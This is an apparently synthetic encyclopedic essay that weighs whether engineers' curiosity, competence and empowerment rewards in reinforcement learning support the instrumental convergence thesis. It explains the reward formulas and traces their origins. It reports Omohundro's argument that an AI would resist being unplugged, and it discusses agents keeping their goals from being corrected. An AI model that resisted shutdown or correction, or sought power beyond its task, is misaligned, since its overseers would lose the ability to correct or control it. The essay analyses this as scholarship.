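# Do engineers' curiosity, competence and control rewards support instrumental convergence?

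## The two ideas and the argument that joins them

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different terminal goals will share many instrumental goals. An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. For example, someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to corner the tin market would both benefit from learning more, improving their skills and gaining some influence over events. The thesis extends this to artificial agents. It matters for AI safety because, if the thesis is right, a machine with a harmless-looking goal might seek knowledge, skill and power that nobody asked it to seek.

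The other idea comes from engineering. Since the early 1990s, engineers have given learning machines extra reward for finding new information, acquiring skills and gaining control over their surroundings. Some writers treat this practice as evidence for instrumental convergence. Others think it has a more ordinary explanation, and the two sides disagree about what a reward is and what it does.

### Agents, rewards and plans

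Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, and the environment is everything those actions affect. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and acts, then receives a new state and a single number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy.

Reward is immediate, and a good agent has to look further. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, therefore distinguishes the reward for a step from the value of a state, which is how much reward the agent can expect to accumulate from that state onwards. A quiet chess position may pay nothing now and still have high value. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the value of starting in state $s_0$ and following policy $\pi$ is

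$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ marks an average over everything that chance might do. The agent's job is to find the policy that makes this sum largest.

Some agents also have a model, an internal account of how the environment responds to actions. An agent with a model can plan by running candidate sequences of actions through the model and comparing the predicted total rewards before acting. Planning gives rise to instrumental goals. For example, a planner rewarded only for opening a chest will fetch the key, even though fetching it is not rewarded, because every plan that opens the chest requires the key.

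A "reward" is a signal that the designer uses in training. The definition doesn't specify what the trained agent pursues, or whether the agent pursues that thing as a means or as an end.

### What Omohundro and Bostrom proposed

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the thesis its first well-known form in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings the following year. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

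Omohundro reaches this conclusion through economics. Omohundro (2009), in the transcript *AGI-08 Talk*, asks the listener to imagine preferring Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. A person with those preferences drives in circles, wasting time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. A system that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove such faults, and in the limit it will behave as an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that scores every outcome and picks the action with the best average score. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, derives the drives from this for a robot that cares only about winning games of chess against good players. The robot would benefit from better search algorithms, more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. It would acquire information through better sensors or by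 spying. It would also resist anyone who tried to unplug it, since an unplugged robot wins no games.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its name and standard wording. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he holds that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals (his term for terminal goals) and in a wide range of situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The word "implying" marks an important step from a claim about what would help an agent to a prediction about how agents will behave.

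Bostrom's list has five entries, and Omohundro's drives overlap with most of them. Sorted by the three things that engineers reward, the two lists look like this:

| | Omohundro's drives | Bostrom's instrumental values | Engineers' reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | acquiring information, exploring for resources, modelling oneself | "many kinds of information", listed under cognitive enhancement | curiosity reward |
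| Ability | self-improvement, efficiency | cognitive enhancement, technological perfection | competence reward |
| Control | acquiring resources | resource acquisition | empowerment |
| Outside the three | self-protection, protecting one's utility function | self-preservation, goal-content integrity | no direct counterpart |

Control rewards match some of the proposed instrumental goals only loosely. They measure what an agent can bring about, and stocks of matter, energy and computing power are only one source of that ability. Self-preservation is indirectly linked to control, because a destroyed agent controls nothing. Goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's terminal goals from being altered, has no such link. So even if the argument from engineering succeeded completely, it would support only part of what Omohundro and Bostrom proposed, and the unsupported part includes resistance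 to having one's goals corrected.

Both authors allow exceptions, and Bostrom describes his in more detail. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own. Learning also takes time and effort. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. In formal decision theory, the value of a piece of information is the expected result of the best decision made with it minus the expected result of the best decision made without it, so a fact that could never change a decision is worth nothing. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds another exception, in which two AIs share the same goal and the weaker may do best by destroying itself so that the stronger can take over.

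Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive". Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, but nobody would say people have a drive to do it.

### Why engineers add rewards for curiosity, competence and control

Suppose a robot receives reward only for leaving a building, and that leaving takes twenty correct moves in a row with four options at each. Random choices will succeed about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Until the first success, every action earns zero reward, so the learning algorithm has no basis for preferring one to another. This is the problem of sparse reward. The classical remedies add some randomness to the agent's choices, for instance by having it usually take the action that looks best and occasionally a random one. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that such methods explore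 too inefficiently to find the best solution when feedback is sparse.

Engineers respond by adding a second reward that arrives much more often. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) writes the total as

$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i},$$

where $r_t^{e}$ is the task reward, $r_t^{i}$ is an intrinsic reward that the agent generates for itself, and $\beta$ sets how much the intrinsic part counts. A curiosity reward might pay the agent whenever its prediction of the next observation turns out wrong. A competence reward might pay it for improving at goals it has set itself. Empowerment, the main control reward, is a measure in bits of how much the agent's possible actions can affect what it later senses.

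None of these rewards is defined in terms of the building or the exit. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes intrinsic rewards as often separate from any specific task objective, a generality that readers of Omohundro will notice. If the same bonus helps a robot leave a building and a game-playing program find treasure, it may track something useful whatever the goal.

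However, engineers sometimes want the bonus only as a temporary aid to training. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the intrinsic bonus a weight that can shrink during training. It warns that a persistent bonus may pull the trained policy away from the best solution, because the agent keeps revisiting what it has already learned instead of collecting task reward.

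### The argument from the engineering record

The fullest attempt to join the two ideas is Jacob Cannell's 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. Cannell argues that empowerment is instrumentally convergent for nearly all terminal goals, and that curiosity is a subgoal of empowerment because an agent that predicts the world better can steer it better. He concludes that a safe AI could aim to empower people without first learning their values in detail. Omohundro proposed an early version of the convergence thesis in 2008, but Cannell says a group of researchers at the University of Hertfordshire had recognised the same principle in 2005.

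Their papers partly support him. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv conjectured that there is a "local and universal utility function", one signal that could serve any species. Sugar gives a bacterium time to move to more places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. All three provide potential for control. Their companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), offers the rule of thumb that anyone who does not know what to do should choose the actions that lead to more status, power, money and control.

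This is recognisably the idea that control is useful for almost anything, but it falls short of Omohundro's prediction that nearly every sufficiently powerful AI will seek control. Klyubin and colleagues also had a different motive. They observed that death alone gives evolution very little feedback, a problem engineers share when rewards are sparse, and they proposed empowerment as a local signal that would make the search for good adaptations smoother and faster.

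As experimental support, Cannell lists agents whose only reward was an approximation of empowerment. They moved to the centres of rooms and mazes, used keys, escaped predators in grid worlds, learned to run and hop, and opened doors. He concedes that these worlds are simple and that the agents often started with a known model of them. The reasoning can be set out in premises as follows.

1. If information, ability and control help with most goals, then a reward for gaining them, defined without reference to any one task, should help agents on many unrelated tasks.
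2. Engineers working on unrelated tasks have repeatedly arrived at rewards for just these things.
3. Agents trained with such rewards have learned useful behaviour, sometimes with no task reward at all.
4. The best explanation of 2 and 3 is that information, ability and control do help with most goals.
5. Capable agents pursue what helps with their goals.
6. Therefore capable agents with very different terminal goals will pursue information, ability and control.

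Cannell never lays out the argument this way. His explicit argument is mostly the reverse, that because convergence is true, some approximation of empowerment should be a useful reward. But he also cites the experiments as direct evidence that the plans of agents with different goals converge fairly quickly, and there he infers the thesis from the success of the rewards.

A successful prediction can support a thesis, but how much it does so here depends on how much more probable the engineering record would be if the thesis were true than if it were false. If engineers would have built the same bonuses in either case, the record hardly counts. Premise 5 plays the role of "implying" in Bostrom's claim. The experiments on Cannell's list cannot establish that premise, because in each of them a designer supplied the motive, for example by rewarding the agent for control.

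The sample-efficiency reply is an objection to both points. Engineers add these bonuses because an agent new to its task would otherwise need far too much experience to learn it when reward is sparse. The bonuses' success is therefore evidence about how to learn quickly and doesn't indicate what an agent would pursue once it understood its environment and could plan.

The reply that these rewards are mere aids to learning fits curiosity better than control. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, point out that empowerment, unlike most curiosity measures, is meant to identify preferred states once the agent knows how its environment works, not to drive exploration. Because empowerment is most useful after that learning is done, it is hard to dismiss as only a learning aid.

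### Three claims that are easy to run together

Suppose a woman moves to Lisbon. Knowing Portuguese will help her whether she has come to open a restaurant, study medieval charters or surf. She may still not take lessons, perhaps because she is staying for only six weeks, has a husband who translates, or never thinks of it. But suppose she does learn the language, and years later, back home with no Portuguese speakers nearby, she still spends her evenings reading Portuguese novels because she enjoys the language. Something she took up as a means has then become an end.

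The same three steps separate the claims that people defend under the name of instrumental convergence:

- The usefulness claim: information, competence and control help with most goals in most environments.
- The pursuit claim: capable goal-directed agents will in fact seek information, competence and control.
- The lasting-drive claim: learned agents will come to want these things for their own sake.

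If the woman's language school gave a small prize for every new word and its pupils learned faster as a result, the prizes would correspond to the intrinsic reward. Their success would be decent evidence that vocabulary is worth having, but poor evidence about who would have studied without prizes, and almost no evidence about who would still love the language after the prizes stopped.

Bostrom asserts the usefulness claim and infers the pursuit claim from it. He does not assert the lasting-drive claim, and he remarks that an agent might not value knowledge and understanding for their own sakes. Cannell's essay is harder to classify. It derives curiosity, fun and the wish for status from empowerment, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out in a comment that this could mean two things. People might innately want empowerment and learn during their lives that status brings it,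 or the genome might make people want status directly because status tended to empower their ancestors. Byrnes accepted only the second reading, since people start doing things for fun long before they could know that fun will empower them, and Cannell replied that this was mostly what he meant. On that reading, evolution plays the same role as the engineer. People have the want because it was useful, but they don't need to know that it is useful in order to have it.

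Each claim therefore needs a different kind of evidence. Evidence that the bonuses help across a wide range of cases can directly support the usefulness claim. The pursuit claim requires examples of agents that seek information or control without being rewarded for it. For the lasting-drive claim, the relevant examples are agents that keep seeking information or control after it has stopped being useful.

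## How curiosity, competence and control rewards are computed

Curiosity, competence and control rewards each turn an agent's experience into a number at every step, but they change differently over time. In a building that a robot has explored for a month, most curiosity rewards are almost zero. A competence reward is small once the robot has mastered its skills, while a control reward can be as large on the last day as on the first. This difference matters for the argument from engineering because a trained agent can't get any more of a reward that vanishes as it learns.

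### Counting visits

The simplest curiosity reward is a tally. The agent records how many times, $n$, it has tried each action in each state, and the bonus shrinks as the tally grows. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, describe the standard form,

$$r^i = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\beta = 1$, the first visit pays 1, the hundredth pays 0.1 and the ten-thousandth pays 0.01.

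The bonus uses a square root because, after an agent has tried an action $n$ times, the error in its estimate of the action's average result shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The bonus therefore tracks how uncertain that estimate still is. Some designers use $1/n$ instead, which shrinks faster and falls to 0.0001 by the ten-thousandth visit. Either bonus can make an unfamiliar corridor look worth entering even though no task reward has ever come from it.

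Counting visits works in a small grid but fails in most larger worlds. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a simulated walking robot whose states and actions together have 26 dimensions. Dividing each dimension into just ten bins would produce a table with $10^{26}$ entries. The robot would hardly ever return to the same entry, so nearly every entry it reached would count as new.

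Bellemare and colleagues get round this with a pseudo-count. They use a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each observation on the basis of earlier ones. If the model gives a game screen probability $\rho$ before the agent sees it and $\rho'$ immediately afterwards, the pseudo-count is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

If one sighting raises a screen's probability from 1% to 1.98%, the formula gives a pseudo-count of one, as if the agent had seen the screen once before. If the probability rises only to 1.01%, the pseudo-count is about 99, because one more sighting has barely changed the model. The method also treats a new screen that resembles familiar ones as partly familiar. In *Freeway*, an Atari game where a chicken crosses a road, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing. It then grew roughly in line with the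 number of crossings but stayed well below the true count.

### Prediction error and the noisy television

A second kind of curiosity reward pays the agent for being wrong. The agent has a model that predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action, and the reward is the size of the mistake. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, use

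$$r^i_t = \left\lVert f(s_t, a_t) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \right\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi$ condenses the next image into a short list of features and $f$ is the model's prediction of that list. The model keeps training on whatever the agent sees. In a predictable world its mistakes therefore shrink and the reward fades. A robot that has opened the same drawer fifty times knows what is in it.

Burda and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, without giving them the score or any signal that a game had ended. In one version, the features came from a network that had learned to infer the agent's actions from successive images. Agents using these features outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games.

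The agents also learned to avoid dying, although nothing penalised death. Dying sent them back to the start of the game, which gave little reward because they could already predict it. Staying alive helped them find novelty, much as staying switched on would help Omohundro's chess robot win games. But this effect depends on the games restarting somewhere familiar. Burda and colleagues also suggest that novelty and points coincide more often in games than they might elsewhere, because designers lay out levels to guide players onward. In some games, including *Ice Hockey*, curious agents could do worse than random ones.

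A well-known flaw of using prediction error as a curiosity reward is that random events keep producing reward after the agent has nothing left to learn from them. For example, an agent watching a fair coin soon learns that heads and tails are equally likely. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, its best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is still 0.25 on every toss. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent stays in front of a screen of static because it can never predict the next frame.

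Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze of nine rooms, with a goal in the room farthest from the start, and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Agents with a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach the goal every time when there was no television. Adding it slowed their learning drastically, although some eventually reached the goal consistently after a long enough run.

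The reward fails because it mixes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and goes away with more experience, with aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the world that experience can't remove. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* measures this failure with a simulated car in a valley. In the noisy version, an extra control freezes the car and replaces its observation with random numbers. The experimenters divided the car's possible states into 100 bins and recorded what share each agent visited.

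| Curiosity reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

The learned features in the first row are meant to filter out anything the agent cannot influence. They gave no protection against the noise here, probably because the agent's own action switched it on. Learning progress, which rewards improvement in the model's predictions, was least affected by the noise, but it explored less than the first two methods when there was no noise. These results are averages over five runs in one small environment, and the ranking could differ elsewhere.

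### Random network distillation and information gain

Random network distillation keeps the idea of paying for errors but changes what the agent has to predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a neural network $f$ whose weights they set at random and never change. A second network, $\hat{f}$, learns to imitate the first on the observations $x$ that the agent collects. The reward is the remaining error,

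$$r^i = \left\lVert \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \right\rVert^2.$$

The first network's outputs are arbitrary, but they are always the same for the same input, so the agent never has to predict anything random. Most of the remaining error comes from too little training on similar inputs. To check this, the experimenters trained the second network on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The more examples of the other digit the training set contained, the lower the network's error on unseen examples of that digit.

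The method's coverage still dropped by more than a third in the car experiment, probably because every burst of static is a new input that the second network has never been trained on.

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves what this error measures for infinitely wide networks. The expected distillation error at a given input equals, up to a constant factor, the variance among the outputs of many networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The reward is therefore high where equally well-trained networks would still give different outputs. Real networks have finite width, so the equivalence holds only approximately for them.

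How quickly the reward fades is less settled. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, point out that the rate isn't clearly defined because it depends on how the second network trains. In their alternative, the target's output varies slightly at each visit, drawn from a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ visits, the best prediction is the average of the $n$ outputs. The expected squared distance between that average and the true mean is $\sigma^2/n$, so an ideal learner's reward would fade on the $1/n$ schedule without counting visits.

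Information gain addresses the television more directly. The agent holds a probability distribution over possible descriptions $\theta$ of how the world works, and the reward is how far a new observation moves that distribution. Houthooft and colleagues write it as

$$r^i_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(\theta \mid \xi_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\middle\|\, p(\theta \mid \xi_t)\,\right],$$

where $\xi_t$ is the agent's history so far and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new beliefs differ from the old ones.

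Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that a lever always opens a door and that it never does. The agent learns which is true from the first pull and earns 1 bit, then earns nothing for a second pull. If the agent already knows that a coin is fair, each toss has 1 bit of surprise but zero information gain, because no result changes what the agent believes about the coin.

Information gain is hard to compute because working out the updated beliefs exactly is usually infeasible. Houthooft and colleagues approximate them with a neural network that stores a probability distribution for each weight. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) concludes that information gain is powerful in theory but still hard to estimate efficiently in difficult tasks. Some versions compare the predictions of several models, which deals with white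 noise but requires training all of them.

Unlike the decision-theoretic value of information, these rewards don't depend on what the information is for. The lever is worth 1 bit whether the door leads to the only exit or to an empty cupboard. So when a curiosity bonus helps on many tasks, it supports a fairly loose version of the usefulness claim, namely that an agent gathering information indiscriminately tends to pick up some that it needs.

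### Competence: paying for improvement

Learning progress is the difference between two errors. If a model's error on some event is $e_n$ before a new observation and $e_{n+1}$ after it, the reward is

$$r^i = e_n - e_{n+1}.$$

When the reward is learning progress, the fair coin earns nothing on average once the model has learned the odds, because the error stays at 0.25. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes the move from prediction error to learning progress as a change from rewarding what surprises the agent to rewarding what it is coming to understand. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a reward for prediction error in 1991 and, in another paper that year, a reward for improvements in the reliability of predictions.

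In practice, comparing two noisy errors gives a noisy reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* therefore trains a second model to estimate how large the earlier error would have been on average, and subtracts the current error from that estimate. The reward fell to about zero within roughly 150 steps on both of the handwritten-digit sequences tested, one perfectly predictable and one random.

A competence reward applies the same subtraction to skills. *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Barto and Şimşek, 2005) defines a skill as a policy with a set of states where it can start and a rule for when it stops. The test world was a small playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two coloured blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey. The monkey cried out only if the bell rang while the room was dark and the music was playing. Starting from scratch, the agent needed fourteen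 steps to make it cry out, including turning the light on to find the right block and then off again. An agent that already knew how to work the light, the music and the bell had a much shorter problem to solve.

Barto and Şimşek tried two rewards for acquiring such skills. The first paid the agent for errors in predicting striking events, such as a change in light or sound. The second paid it for getting better at causing them:

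$$r^i_t = \sum_{o}\ \sum_{s \in I_o,\ s' \in G_o} \left[P_t(s' \mid s, o) - P_{t-1}(s' \mid s, o)\right].$$

Here $o$ is a skill, $I_o$ is the set of states where it can start, and $G_o$ is the set of states that count as success. $P_t(s' \mid s, o)$ is the agent's current estimate of how quickly and reliably the skill leads from $s$ to $s'$, with a maximum of 1. If practice raises one of these estimates from 0.5 to 0.6, the agent earns a reward of 0.1. If the estimate stays at 0.9, the agent earns nothing, however useful the skill is.

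Having skills helped a great deal, but the first reward added little, and giving it more weight slowed learning. The second reward helped early on but later distracted the agent. Barto and Şimşek argue that a single task is the wrong test, because the reward is meant to build skills for many future tasks. Their argument is close to the usefulness claim about competence, but the playroom experiments don't test it, since they measured only how often the agent made the monkey cry out.

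### Control: empowerment

Empowerment depends on what the agent could do next, regardless of what it has learned or practised. *Empowerment*, the 2005 paper by Klyubin and colleagues, treats the agent's actions as messages and its later sensor readings as what comes out at the other end of the line. Empowerment is the capacity of that line, the largest amount of information the agent could send to its own sensors:

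$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S), \qquad I(A; S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A).$$

$A$ is the action, $S$ is the later sensor reading, and $p(a)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$. $H(S)$ is the entropy of the reading, or its uncertainty in advance, and $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference, called mutual information, measures how much of the reading the agent's choice determines. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions, so the result depends on what the agent could do from its present position rather than on what it usually does.

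In a deterministic world an action has only one result, so $H(S \mid A)$ is zero. The formula then reduces to

$$\mathfrak{E} = \log_2(\text{number of distinct reachable outcomes}).$$

An agent whose hundred actions all lead to the same reading has zero empowerment, while one that can reliably produce either of two readings has 1 bit.

In one example, an agent on a square grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay put, and it can sense its position. Moving into a wall leaves it where it is.

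- In an open cell the five actions lead to five different cells, so empowerment is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits.
- Against one wall, one move has the same result as staying put. Four outcomes remain, which gives 2 bits.
- In a corner, two moves have the same result as staying put. Three outcomes remain, which gives $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits.

The corner also shows why the definition includes a maximum. If the agent chose its five actions equally often, it would stay in the corner three times out of five, and the mutual information would be only 1.37 bits. The agent reaches the maximum of 1.58 bits by choosing actions so that each of the three outcomes has a probability of one third.

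Empowerment rises when the agent looks more steps ahead. Klyubin and colleagues show that an agent on an open grid can reach $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells within $n$ steps. For five steps that is 61 cells, or 5.93 bits, even though there are 3,125 possible sequences of five actions. If they add a box that the agent can push and see, five-step empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent now controls the box's position as well as its own. If the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, because it includes only the control that the agent can perceive.

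Random noise doesn't inflate empowerment the way it inflates prediction error. On a floor so slippery that every action sends the agent to a random nearby cell, the agent can't influence where it lands, so its empowerment is zero. A television that flickers regardless of what the agent does adds no empowerment. A remote control with one button for a random channel adds one option to the agent's five, which raises empowerment in an open cell from 2.32 to at most 2.58 bits.

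A remote with a separate button for every channel would add more empowerment, even if there were nothing worth watching. Klyubin and colleagues accept this consequence in *Empowerment*. If a creature in total darkness could produce a flash and see it, selection for empowerment would preserve both the flash and the eyes, even if flashing did the creature no good. Empowerment rewards useless control, just as curiosity rewards useless information. Its formula contains no goals, unlike the formula for POWER, Alexander Turner's measure of how well an agent could do, averaged over many possible goals.

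### Rewards that fade and rewards that persist

Suppose an agent visits the same open cell 10,000 times. The table shows how much it receives there from several rewards, with the coin-toss reward for comparison. The units differ, so only the change over time can be compared between rows.

| Reward | First time | 10,000th time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count bonus, $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 1 | 0.01 | about 199 |
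| Count bonus, $1/n$ | 1 | 0.0001 | about 10 |
| Squared error on a fair coin, with a perfect model | 0.25 | 0.25 | about 2,500 |
| One-step empowerment | 2.32 | 2.32 | about 23,200 |

Rewards for improvement fade because each one is the difference between a new level and the previous one, so together they add up to the final level minus the starting level. For any one pair of start and goal states, Barto and Şimşek's second reward can total no more than 1, however long the agent practises. Total expected information gain is also limited when there are finitely many possible descriptions of the world, because an agent cannot lose more uncertainty than it began with. A noisy television prevents this fading only when the reward formula treats noise as something the agent could learn.

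Empowerment has no such ceiling because it rewards the agent for being in a position, and the position is equally good on every visit. The agent's own estimate can still change. Salge and colleagues note in *Empowerment*, their introduction to the subject, that this estimate is only as good as the agent's model of the world. An agent that hasn't yet discovered the walls might estimate a corner's empowerment at 2.32 bits, then lower the estimate to 1.58 after bumping into them. Further experience doesn't reduce it unless the world changes.

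Empowerment is not designed for exploration. It gives an agent no reason to explore if the agent already has high empowerment where it stands, even if it knows little about its surroundings. A curiosity reward would lead the same agent to explore, so Salge and colleagues describe the two as complements.

A persistent reward can conflict with the task permanently. Suppose a charging point in the corner of the grid gives a task reward of 0.5 for every step the agent spends there. An agent that also receives its full empowerment as a bonus gets a total of 2.08 per step in the corner and 2.32 per step in the open, so it never settles at the charger. With a count bonus instead, the conflict disappears, because after 10,000 visits to each cell the bonus is about 0.01 everywhere and the agent receives much more reward at the charger. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that maximises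 empowerment will not seek out a goal state whose empowerment is low. This limits the claim that control is useful, since some goals require an agent to give up options.

An agent can keep repeating a behaviour after the reward for it has faded. Barto and Şimşek found this when they investigated why their first reward had failed to help. They had intended the agent to move on from events it had mastered, and the reward did diminish as planned, but the agent's learned estimates of the value of its actions changed more slowly. It went on assigning a high value to some actions long after they had stopped earning any bonus, so it kept returning to events it had already mastered, at the expense of the task.

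## How independent the rediscoveries were

The formulas for curiosity, competence and control have little in common, so several groups of engineers may seem to have reached the same conclusion independently. Premise 2 of the argument from engineering relies on that independence. If the groups all worked from one source, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

### What a repeated discovery is worth

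Suppose someone gives the usefulness claim a 20% chance of being true before hearing anything about engineering. The odds are then 1 to 4. Suppose also that a team of engineers is twice as likely to come up with one of these rewards if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' theorem gives the effect of learning that a team has done so:

$$\frac{P(H \mid D)}{P(\neg H \mid D)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(D \mid H)}{P(D \mid \neg H)},$$

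where $H$ is the usefulness claim and $D$ is the discovery. The last fraction is 2, so the odds rise to 2 to 4, which is a probability of 33%.

If two more teams make the discovery separately, each doubles the odds again. But if they just copy the first team, they would have done so whether or not the claim was true, and the probability stays at 33%. Most borrowing falls in between, because engineers tend to borrow ideas that look promising for their own problem. For example, if a team that has heard of the reward adopts it 90% of the time when the claim is true and 75% of the time when it is false, each adoption multiplies the odds by 1.2.

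| Three teams | Odds multiplied by | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 67% |
| One discovers, two borrow with some judgement | 2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.88 | 42% |
| One discovers, two copy | 2 | 33% |

Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, but the example shows how much depends on who had read whom.

The calculation requires that, once the truth or falsity of the principle is taken as given, one discovery doesn't make another more likely. Discoveries of a true principle will still tend to occur together because the principle is true, but this doesn't undermine the calculation. In *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*, Fitelson develops a theory of independent evidence from suggestions by the nineteenth-century philosopher C. S. Peirce. He argues that only a very small class of the measures philosophers use for strength of evidence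 treats independent evidence properly.

People who have never met can still fail to be independent. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four meanings of "independent opinion" and show that which of them applies depends on the causal network around the people, including any evidence they all see. For example, two engineers who have never met share a source if both have watched a toddler explore a kitchen.

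### From puzzle-solving monkeys to curious machines

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull held that all behaviour serves bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, either directly or through something the animal has learned to connect with them. On this view, a rat explores because exploring has led to food. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) recounts the experiments that undermined this theory. Under some conditions hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. In 1950 Harry Harlow and his colleagues reported that rhesus monkeys, given no food or water as a reward, worked at a mechanical puzzle for many hours until they could unlatch it without mistakes. Harlow apparently coined the term "intrinsic motivation" that year.

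One response was to add a drive for each new finding, such as a manipulation drive for the monkeys and an activity drive for rats that liked running in wheels. In 1959 Robert White objected that these drives were too unlike hunger to be classed with it, because they correspond to no bodily deficit and nothing ends them the way a meal ends hunger. He grouped them under competence, meaning effective interaction with the environment, and thought that the urge to acquire it occupied animals when they had no emergency to deal with. In 1960 Daniel Berlyne concentrated on what makes things interesting, and proposed novelty, surprise and complexity, among other things. Karl Groos had described the desire for control much earlier, writing in a 1901 book on play that people want "to be ourselves the producers of effects".

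Psychologists had described all three motives decades before engineers rewarded machines for them, and the engineers who worked on competence explicitly drew on that psychology. The idea that an agent should practise skills before it needs them was White's, and Barto and Şimşek wrote that his paper guided them. They also used Berlyne's work to help decide which events should be rewarding. Their first reward, for prediction errors, came from research on how dopamine neurons in animal brains respond to novelty. The timing was partly due to engineering, since new methods for representing skills as reusable units had just made the project practical.

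Jürgen Schmidhuber has a better claim to independence. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), he complained that other people's systems built their models of the world from random experience, and so wasted training time on what the models had already learned or could never learn. He introduced a reward for learning progress to cut that waste. In a test world of 100 states, where some reactions were random and others were not, the model's error fell up to ten times faster than with random search. None of the paper's sixteen references is on the psychology of motivation. Still, Schmidhuber called his two effects "curiosity" and "boredom", which he knew from his own experience.

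His paper also mentions related ideas in a report that Sebastian Thrun and Knut Möller had issued that March, and Barto lists an "exploration bonus" that Richard Sutton published in 1991. These researchers were all trying to get learning machines to collect better data, and that shared aim is another kind of common source. People working on the same problem can reach the same solution without copying each other, and the solution may then show more about the problem than about what is useful for most goals.

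Later curiosity rewards are harder to count as separate discoveries. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, credit Schmidhuber with first suggesting the approach that most of the field uses, defining a special reward and giving it to an ordinary learning algorithm. Barto co-wrote the paper, so his group drew on both psychology and Schmidhuber's work. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, describes several later projects as versions of his own. He has an obvious interest in claiming priority, but if he is right, the large number of curiosity rewards adds little to the evidence. By then he was also relating his theory to Berlyne and to Jean Piaget's work on child development, though he considered their ideas too informal to build a machine from.

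Empowerment had different sources. Besides the bacteria, chimpanzees and bank accounts described earlier, *Empowerment* cites the psychologist James Gibson, who proposed that animals see the world in terms of what it lets them perceive and do. It also cites the board game Othello, where strategy improved sharply once players noticed the importance of "mobility", the number of moves open to them. The mathematics came from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Othello is the most interesting of these because mobility helps a player win for reasons unrelated to animal psychology, although it is only one game with one goal.

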